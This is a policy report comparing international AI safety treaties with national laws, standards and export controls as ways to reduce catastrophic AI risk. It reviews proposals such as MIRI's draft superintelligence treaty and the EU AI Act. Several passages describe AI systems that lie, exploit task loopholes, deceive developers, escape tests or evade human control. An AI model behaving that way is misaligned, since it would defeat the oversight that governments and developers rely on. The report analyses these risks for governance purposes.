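# International AI safety agreements compared with national regulation, standards and unilateral measures

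## The instruments, and the risks they are meant to reduce

An international AI safety agreement is an agreement between states to limit or manage the development or use of dangerous AI. It may be a treaty, which binds its parties under international law, or a non-binding declaration. Governments can also pursue the same goal by regulating companies on their own territory, agreeing on common standards for testing and reporting, or acting alone to influence what happens abroad, for example by refusing to export chips. A government can use several of these instruments at once. Its governance portfolio is the set of instruments it uses and the way it divides effort among them.

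The dispute is mostly about whether to prioritize international agreements, national regulation, standards or unilateral measures, since political attention and technical staff are scarce. It concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of mass death or of a permanent loss of human control.

### Three routes to catastrophe

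How far a country can protect itself by regulating AI at home depends on how a catastrophe would come about. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, is too quick to give a general answer of "no, not effectively". Its reasons are that no country has a monopoly on development, that the harm crosses borders, and that governments that fear falling behind hesitate to impose strict rules alone.

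The most familiar route is misuse, in which people use AI to do deliberate harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. One country can do a good deal to reduce this risk by requiring developers on its soil to keep safeguards in place and by hardening its own infrastructure against attacks from anywhere. It has far less control once a developer abroad publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, for anyone to download. Nobody can then recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. A country can therefore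 contain misuse on its own only while every model with the dangerous capability is under its law.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. According to Bengio and colleagues, this requires a system that can undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about the likelihood: some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others consider loss of control itself implausible. A country can forbid its own developers to build or release such a system, but this does not protect it from one built elsewhere, because software with internet access can spread across borders. National law would be enough if every developer able to build such a system were in one country, for as long as that lasted. In 2024, however, just under two-thirds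 of notable AI models came from the United States and about a quarter from China, so more than one government must act, though the number is small.

The remaining route is war, or a race between states so reckless that it causes one of the other two disasters. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, gives the example of a malfunctioning AI system in a military's nuclear command. A race increases the danger more slowly, as a government that believes its rival is skipping safety measures has a reason to skip them too. A country can unilaterally keep AI out of its own nuclear command and decline to race, but it cannot make its rival do either. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* lists preventing war among the field's main themes and adds that competition between states leaves less room for cooperation. By contrast, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh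 (2026) set military AI aside in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report for the World Internet Conference in China, and treat catastrophic risk mainly as loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

### Four families of instrument

International agreements are one type of instrument. One example is the non-binding Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at a summit in Britain in 2023.

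National regulation is law that a single jurisdiction makes and enforces. In this report, the term includes the laws of US states and of the European Union, whose AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring.

A standard is an agreed technical or procedural specification, such as a method for testing a model. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The G7, a group of wealthy democracies, has a disclosure standard, the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, which companies use to report how they manage risks.

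A unilateral measure is a step that one state takes to affect AI abroad without other states' consent. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment used to make them. CeSIA notes that the motive was largely military and economic rather than AI safety. The measure is not purely unilateral, because the Netherlands and Japan help to enforce it.

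| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | What a violator faces | Whom it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States that ratify it | The parties, or a body they create | Whatever the text provides, from talks to sanctions | States that stay out or leave |
| Non-binding agreement | Nobody in law | Nobody; peers and the public can press | Lost reputation, or others dropping their own promises | Anyone willing to bear the criticism |
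| National regulation | Companies and people active in the jurisdiction | Regulators and courts | Fines, orders, loss of the market | Developers who neither work nor sell there |
| Standard | Those who adopt it, or whose law or contract requires it | Certifiers, customers, sometimes regulators | A lost certificate or contract | Non-adopters |
| Unilateral measure, such as an export control | The acting state's exporters, and foreign firms that depend on its technology | The acting state | Penalties for the seller, lost supply for the buyer | States with their own supply, and the acting state's own AI developers |

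Private companies build nearly all of the most powerful models, and a treaty ordinarily binds them only through the domestic law of the states that join. States that joined a treaty on frontier AI would therefore still have to regulate at the national level. An export control slows AI development in the target country but does not restrict developers at home, so by itself it does not reduce the risk of a loss of control that begins in the country imposing it.

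What a rule regulates matters as much as who makes it. Baker distinguishes rules on the uses of AI, on its development, and on its industrial inputs, above all the computing power for training. Limits on uses deal fairly well with misuse but do little about a system that malfunctions or escapes control while doing something the rules allow. A government worried about that has to regulate development or chips.

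### Leakage, and why safety is undersupplied

Leakage is the movement of a restricted activity to a place where the restriction does not apply. A company may relocate to a country with looser rules. But a leading AI developer cannot move its staff and data centres quickly, so much of the leakage may instead occur as customers and investment gradually move to foreign rivals that the restriction does not cover.

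Leakage stems from an older problem, which is that whoever invests in safety gets only part of the benefit. Bengio and colleagues write that AI companies have too little reason to prevent harm because much of it falls on third parties, and that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks falling behind a less careful one. Governments can face the same problem.

In a hypothetical example, countries A and B each host a leading developer, and each is considering a safety rule that would cost its own economy 6 units. A catastrophe would hit both countries, so each rule that either adopts is worth 4 units to A and 4 to B. If both adopt the rule, each loses 6, gains 8 and ends up 2 better off. If only A adopts it, A loses 6, gains 4 and ends up 2 worse off, while B gains 4. Each country does better by not adopting the rule, whatever the other does, so neither adopts it, although both would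 be better off if both did.

More generally, suppose there are *n* similar countries, and each country that adopts a rule bears a cost *c* and provides a benefit *b* to every country, including itself. A country gains from adopting the rule alone if *b* > *c*, while all of them gain from adopting it together if *nb* > *c*. Countries acting separately therefore provide too little safety when *c/n* < *b* < *c*, as in the example, where 3 < 4 < 6.

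Leakage widens the gap, because restricted work can move from A to B when A acts alone. If half of it moves, A's rule is worth only 2 to each country, and A ends up 4 worse off. When a share *l* of the work leaks, A gains from acting alone only if (1 − *l*)*b* > *c*, so with half leaking, the benefit *b* to A would have to exceed 12 instead of 6. An agreement between the two countries stops the work from moving to B. It may also lower A's cost, because part of the 6 probably comes from losing ground to B, which A avoids if B slows down as well.

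By the same reasoning, the case for an agreement is weaker when a government thinks the danger is so grave that its own rule would do its own population more good than harm, because it then has reason to act whatever other governments do. How much safety is undersupplied therefore depends partly on what governments believe about the risk. Coordination also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues list lost sovereignty, less room to experiment with different rules, and long negotiations among countries that want different things.

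What governments have built so far shows some sign of undersupply. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026. Most were fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation, but fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and the exchange of risk information across borders was among the clearest gaps. Much of the benefit of sharing near misses goes to other countries, so the theory predicts a shortfall there. But controls on how AI systems are deployed, which protect the country that has them, were about as rare as the reporting arrangements, so the evidence is mixed.

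### Binding force, participation and depth

People often call an agreement "strong" without distinguishing between its binding force, participation and depth. An agreement has binding force if a state that breaks its promise also breaks international law. Participation is how many states join, and whether they include the ones that matter. Depth is how much the agreement demands beyond what its members would have done anyway.

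Participation, binding force and depth vary independently. The Bletchley Declaration has wide participation, no binding force and little depth. COCOM, the committee through which a group of Western states coordinated a Cold War embargo on the Eastern Bloc, had few members and no treaty, but its members had to give up real trade. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is binding and nearly universal, and it is deep for the states without nuclear weapons, which renounce them in return for help with civilian nuclear technology.

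The more an agreement demands, the fewer states tend to join. Baker expects a small group to agree faster, but with less legitimacy among countries that would suffer the harm without having had a say. One way to address this is to start with a few states and let others join later. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with chemical weapons. Their 1990 accord included a pledge to work towards a global ban, and the 1993 convention was open to every state.

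### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has drawn up a binding AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of Europe's overview of its work on AI, calls the convention the world's first internationally binding legal text on the subject.

The convention, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It mostly does not cover catastrophic risk. Article 3 excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could argue that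 training a dangerous model interferes with them, but the convention does not oblige it to take that view. The convention sets no limit on capability or on training compute (the total number of calculations used to train a model). Its closest provision to a prohibition is Article 16, which requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with those values.

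Enforcement is light. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, parties report on what they have done. They set up their own oversight bodies and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The text contains no penalties, and a party can leave on little more than three months' notice.

The convention is not yet in force either. It needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a government register, listed 21 signatories: the European Union and 20 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China. Only the EU had ratified, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the waiting period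 would delay entry into force until 1 April 2027. China, which took no part in the drafting, could join only once the convention is in force, and only if invited with the consent of every existing party.

The EU's ratification also shows that a treaty can be binding without requiring much change. Each party chooses how to deal with private companies, and the EU declared that it would meet this duty through its AI Act, which it had adopted in 2024. For companies in Europe, the treaty therefore mainly adds an international promise to keep existing rules. None of this makes the convention a poor human rights treaty. Its preamble also allows for further instruments on specific issues, so states could in principle add an agreement on catastrophic risk later.

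### Five approaches to international governance

A new treaty is only one way to govern AI across borders. Maas and Villalobos, in *International AI Institutions*, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, distinguish five approaches, which run roughly from the least new machinery to the most:

1. States regulate at home and rely on the effects abroad. Those effects can be direct, as with export controls, or can come about because foreign companies and governments copy the rules of a large market, a pattern known as the Brussels effect when the market is the EU.
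2. States apply the international law they already have. On this view human rights law, the law of war and the rules on state responsibility cover AI, and the task is to spell out how.
3. States adapt existing institutions, for instance by giving the G20 a coordinating committee on AI or by changing the mandate of an international standards body.
4. States create new institutions on familiar models, such as a scientific panel on AI that resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.
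5. States invent new kinds of institution, because no past body fits. One candidate is a "regulatory market", in which governments license private regulators that compete to oversee AI companies.

The first approach combines laws that companies follow in order to sell in a market with the denial of technology to a rival. These work quite differently, and they need to be treated separately when the question is which to lead with, because the rival's cooperation matters far more to one than to the other.

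Maas and Villalobos review 49 proposals for new institutions, but they do not claim that creating institutions is the easiest path. States have recently preferred to extend existing norms and bodies rather than create new ones, and US policy has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements. Maas and Villalobos also warn that proposals modelled on organisations from decades ago often underestimate how much global governance has changed since then.

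## The case for a binding international limit on AI development

Some researchers want a treaty that demands far more than the Council of Europe's. It would stop every country from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that began in technical safety research and has shifted towards policy since 2023. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, make the case in roughly five steps:

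1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed within years.
2. A superintelligence built with present methods may escape human control, and nobody could then undo the harm.
3. The harm would reach every country, wherever the developer was.
4. A country that stops alone gains little, because the next developer carries on.
5. No cheaper measure would reduce the danger enough.

They conclude that the United States and China should lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence everywhere, possibly for decades.

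### Which premise carries the weight

Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median forecasts for when AI can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033, after which progress could speed up sharply. The argument depends on superintelligence arriving before anyone knows how to control it, not on an exact date.

The worry about control starts from how developers make these systems. They train a model by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers until its outputs score well, instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read the system's aims from those numbers or set a goal in them by hand. Users can still trick leading models into producing what their developers forbid, and the models sometimes exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie. These failures are good evidence that training does not reliably produce the intended behaviour, but weaker evidence that a far more capable system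 would try to take over, which remains an extrapolation.

Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance is unacceptable, and that nuclear regulators take strict precautions against far smaller risks.

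That reply is strong but incomplete. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is *p* without a treaty and *q* with one, the loss from a catastrophe is *L*, and the treaty costs *C*. The treaty is worth having if (*p* − *q*)*L* > *C*. When *L* is human extinction, lowering the risk by one percentage point can justify an enormous cost. But the result depends on *p* − *q*, the amount by which the treaty lowers the risk. Even if the risk is 10%, a treaty isn't justified if it leaves the risk unchanged or lowers it no more than a cheaper measure would.

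If loss of control is a real danger, it is hard to dispute that the danger crosses borders. But whether every country must stop depends on how long the halt needs to last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) puts the American lead at seven months. If both countries paused, with no enforcement elsewhere, another country might reach the same point in a couple of years. The two governments could therefore achieve a short halt by themselves, but they would need the rest of the world for a long one.

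The fifth step determines how long a halt must last, and it is where the conclusion is most open to challenge. Scher and colleagues consider several less demanding measures. Governments could wait and pause later, but nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to police its use as well as the training of new ones. They could build defences, but some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may stay much cheaper than protection against them. Developers could have AI systems do alignment research, which aims to give AI the goals its makers intend, but early systems may be too weak or too untrustworthy for that.

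Each of these answers assumes that alignment is hard. If ordinary research solved it in three years, a short pause or a strict licensing law would be enough. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of, say, five years might cut the risk substantially, but they want to prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how much time the problem needs. The case for the treaty depends most on their view of how hard alignment is, which they acknowledge they do not fully defend, offering some general intuitions instead.

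### Four futures

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), two of the same researchers, compare a halt with other directions the world might take. They favour a future in which states first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere, and later use it to halt frontier development until scientists can show that it is safe to continue. Because building the switch does not commit anyone to using it, Barnett and Scher hope for support from people who doubt that AI will escape control but worry about terrorism or war.

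They rate four futures on four dangers. "Bad lock-in" means that harmful values or a stable global tyranny become permanent.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

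In a US national project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher reject this because too much has to go right. They list seven challenges, including keeping the lead, avoiding war, keeping the systems under control and preventing a power grab at home. If each had an independent 80% chance of going well, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of all seven going well would be about 21%.

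Supporters of a binding limit think light regulation cannot last. In their view, governments will want a say once AI matters to their armed forces, and until then companies race each other and cannot protect their models from foreign spies. They also expect some developers to publish powerful models for anyone to use, including terrorists.

Under mutual sabotage, great powers hold each other back by threatening to disrupt rival AI projects. This can keep progress slow without trust, but only while each side can see what the other is doing and can strike before a rival gains a decisive advantage. Nobody knows whether those conditions would last, and each act of sabotage could escalate. Barnett and Scher add that the monitoring needed to keep the threats credible might eventually look much like an agreement.

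The ratings are the judgements of two people who already favoured a halt, and they follow mainly from how the two describe each future. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the risk ratings are for a halt that works, while the difficulty of achieving one appears in a separate list of drawbacks. A halt works only if the great powers sign, find the chips, restrain their researchers, punish violators and eventually agree on how to resume. If one of them signed and cheated, a secret race could follow. The comparison therefore gives good reason to think that a working halt would be the safest of the four futures, but less reason to think that trying for one is the safest policy.

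### What the treaty would contain

Scher and colleagues have drafted a fifteen-article treaty on superintelligence, in answer to the common objection that nobody can say what such a treaty would contain. They describe the numbers in it as best guesses and accept that governments do not yet have the will to sign it.

Articles I to III set out the aim, the definitions and the institutions. Each party promises not to build superintelligence or permit work that materially advances towards it. Superintelligence is defined as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, governs by consensus. A technical body does the daily work. In an emergency its director can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips,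 could accept inspections without becoming a party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

Articles IV and V contain the main limits. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and chips are measured in multiples of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²² FLOP | Report in advance, use approved techniques only, and obtain written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
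| Training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 in 2025 | Register it and keep it in a monitored facility |

The upper limit on training was already below what frontier models used in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best available in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and 50 to 100 existing models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them heavily. The technical body could also exempt safe applications, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

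Governments would have 120 days to find, register and consolidate every cluster above the chip threshold. The threshold follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, running in a low-precision mode at half their top speed, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to go unregistered is of little use for a prohibited training run.

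Articles VI and VII extend control to chip production and use. Factories that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips, and parties normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. Inspectors check what registered chips are running. If they cannot rule out prohibited work, the owner must switch the chips off.

The research restrictions in Articles VIII and IX are probably the most contentious part of the proposal. Parties would ban or closely supervise work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing prohibited research. Scher and colleagues dislike such restrictions but consider them unavoidable, because better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the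 previous year's amount. To keep AI below the same level of ability, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and below two after two years, and inspectors would soon have to look for home computers. Governments would enforce the research rules with penalties, interviews and checks on where former AI researchers work. That may be feasible, since the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

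Article X provides for intelligence gathering, asylum for whistleblowers, and inspections of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 a year in any one country. Its weak point is that every such inspection needs a consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block one on its own soil. The other would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites, which the parties promise not to obstruct.

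Articles XI and XII deal with violators. A party under suspicion has five days to explain itself. The Council can then demand more monitoring, require the party to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party may take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Parties may also take these actions against countries outside the agreement, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. Parties may not use them to change a regime or take territory, and the Council reviews each action afterwards.

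Under the last three articles, the technical body tests new models to check whether the thresholds still make sense, the Council amends the text, and the agreement has no end date. A party can leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. Before leaving, it must hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues find no ready precedent for this condition, and it is hard to imagine either of the two great powers complying with it.

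Because no government is ready for all this, they also outline a gradual approach. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and announce large training runs in advance. Talks on a cap would begin only after these steps.

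The draft largely refutes the objection that a treaty would have no content. It leaves some hard questions, such as what counts as an AI chip, to annexes that have not been written, and the technical body would decide later exactly which research to ban. Scher and colleagues point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty also left the details of inspections to later agreements with each country.

A more serious gap has opened since Scher and colleagues wrote. The draft leaves the use of existing models mostly unrestricted, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that a later agreement might also have to control use, which is harder and more intrusive. Coding agents then spread quickly in early 2026 (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026), so a treaty negotiated now would probably need to control use too.

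### Who would hold the power

An authoritarian government would also like to have registers of chips, inspectors in data centres and files on researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this and propose narrow mandates, shared control and transparency as safeguards. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a company managed to build a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history.

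This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that doing nothing leaves the distribution of power unchanged. It is a weaker argument for preferring a halt to light regulation, because Barnett and Scher rate the danger of a bad lock-in as medium for both. They rate only a US national project as worse than a halt on this risk.

The draft also concentrates power in the United States and China. Each can veto any training run above 10²² FLOP, wherever it takes place, and together they can amend the agreement for everyone. The Council may add members but is not required to. The mutual veto protects other countries from domination by one great power, but not from the two acting together, so they might reasonably ask for seats on the Council before they join.

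### A pause only when the risk is too high

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a milder treaty, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would keep frontier development legal by default but require developers above a compute threshold to submit to audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable.

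The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, such as when auditors cannot tell whether a planned model could evade human control. MIRI's draft prohibits the training run if it exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP, whatever the auditors think. The conditional treaty allows the run unless the institutes decide to stop it. This approach is far better if most large models turn out to be safe, but far worse if the first dangerous one passes its tests.

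The conditional treaty thus depends on good tests, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests are poor. Small changes in the wording of a question can significantly alter a model's score, and the UK's institute has said that testing cannot yet certify a system as safe. Some supporters of a treaty would therefore make developers prove that a system is safe instead of making regulators prove that it is dangerous. They include Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil.

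A compute cap also has a weakness, because compute is only a rough proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can predict this before training. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review also differ on the threshold at which regulation begins. It runs from 10²¹ FLOP, in a proposal by Miotti and Wasil, to 10²⁵, in one by the campaign group PauseAI, a ten-thousandfold range. Some add further tiers. Tolga Bilge's draft, for example, reserves training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and bans it above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

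Another difficulty is choosing who decides. In early 2025, Scholefield and colleagues listed safety institutes or similar bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. The list did not include China, which is unlikely to let a network without a Chinese member halt its companies' work.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published another alternative in its scenario *AI 2040*. The scenario recommends Plan A, in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had a wide audience that included Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

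In *A short summary of AI 2040*, both countries first declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint regulation, and frontier companies must publish their algorithms. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, gives the fullest account of the later years on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The two governments keep nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can audit, and they jointly raise a limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as able as the most brilliant humans, which they guard closely and use to work on alignment. Around 2040, once they are very confident of the result, they give AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear launches, while humans continue to run everyday policy.

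Change would still feel fast under this slowdown. According to the introduction to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, only 8% of Americans would still have paid work by the mid-2030s.

Plan A moves faster than MIRI's halt because it expects the deal to break down, as arms control agreements tend to do after some years or decades. It estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. But chips and algorithms keep improving, and eventually a small laboratory could train a dangerous model without inspectors finding it. On this view, a 50-year pause would probably collapse before its work was finished.

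Plan A's main assumption is that people can get honest alignment research from very capable AI systems that they do not yet trust. Before Plan A appeared, Scher and colleagues called reliance on automated alignment research "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". Plan A addresses part of that criticism, since its systems would work under safeguards and without a race. But researchers would still have to recognise when a system as clever as they are is giving them bad answers. The AI Futures Project leaves the question open. It also includes a stricter option, Plan S, which one team member wrote in the online discussion "might even be better than Plan A".

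MIRI's draft bans the publication of prohibited research, while Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms. One critic of this requirement objected that somebody might release a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. A member of the Plan A team replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant in the discussion noted that if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could use it in secret. Plan A tries to slow the improvement of algorithms by means other than secrecy.

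Plan A is vaguer than MIRI's draft about who decides. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, argues that the plan has no real decision procedures and amounts to half a deal. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked who would set the ceiling, and what would stop them from using that power to create artificial scarcity and profit from it. The objection about missing content therefore has more force against Plan A than against MIRI's draft, which specifies who votes and keeps the existing limits in place if they disagree.

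### How a limit would end

Past treaties offer little guidance on when to lift a limit. Finke surveyed eight, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None defines when its purpose is complete and its obligations end. They mainly cover how a state can withdraw before then. Notice periods range from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to two years in the Washington treaty.

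Relaxing a compute cap would mean raising the permitted amount of training compute in stages. Finke judges possible triggers for this by how accurately they track the real danger, how easily parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have precedents. These criteria conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify but unrelated to whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is related to that, but experts disagree about how much would be enough.

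Finke's proposed limit would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end.

A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke derives this period from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to rival the leading members and starts to build a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would be free to respond by the time the new one opened. The notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

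The plan has weaknesses, some of which Finke acknowledges. Companies that expect a limit to expire can spend its last year preparing to race. Without restrictions on research, the cap would also loosen over time. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, then after five years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, or 243 times as much. The trend might slow under a cap, because many improvements come from large experiments, but a five-year limit on compute alone could lose much of its effect before it expired.

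The largest difference between Finke's plan and MIRI's draft is what happens when the parties disagree. Under the draft, the limit stays in force during a deadlock, which protects against a premature restart but could block a useful technology long after the danger had passed. Under Finke's plan, deadlock eventually ends the limit. Governments would find that easier to sign, but a government that wanted to race would only need to wait. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

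## The case for national regulation first

Any of these treaties would need governments that can make AI companies obey it, and few governments have the laws to do so. Some politicians and campaigners therefore want national regulation first.

Few companies develop frontier AI, and most of them are in the United States and China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, is based in London. A handful of legislatures could therefore regulate most frontier AI development without any foreign government's permission.

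Only governments can force a company to disclose something or punish it for lying. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models only when companies agree, as former British defence secretary Des Browne points out in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. In the United States, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to halt or delay work on models whose capabilities exceed their safeguards. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep those promises.

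A government cannot credibly promise other countries a rule that it has no power to enforce at home. If American officials offered China a cap on training runs today, they would probably need a new law from Congress to enforce it on American companies. A government that already inspects data centres can make a more credible offer, and it knows how much inspection costs.

Most of these people see national law as the first step towards a treaty. Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence domestically and then build a coalition of states that do the same. The campaign group ControlAI describes a domestic ban in similar terms in its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. They disagree with the treaty's advocates mainly about whether national law or the treaty should come first. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), from the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights,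 makes a case for national law that does not depend on a treaty. The committee wants a single AI regulator with the power to enforce its rules, mainly to protect people from the AI systems that already affect them.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach, because it covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is. It works in steps:

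1. Every provider must document its model, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.
2. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks.
3. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.
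4. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and request changes or the model's withdrawal from the market.
5. A provider that breaks the rules or refuses such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

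American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

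California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. The list of incidents that companies must report is narrower. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, though a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers. A model could therefore escape from a test and hack another company without the developer having to report it to the state.

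New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature originally passed would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits that ban.

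Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and adds annual independent audits from 2028. In a July 2026 note, the law firm Morrison Foerster called it the first state law to require them. The audits fill a gap, because under the other two laws the state mostly has to rely on the company's own account of whether it follows its framework.

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.002% of revenue, while the EU's is $1.5 billion, or 3%. California's fine could embarrass such a company but would do little to deter it.

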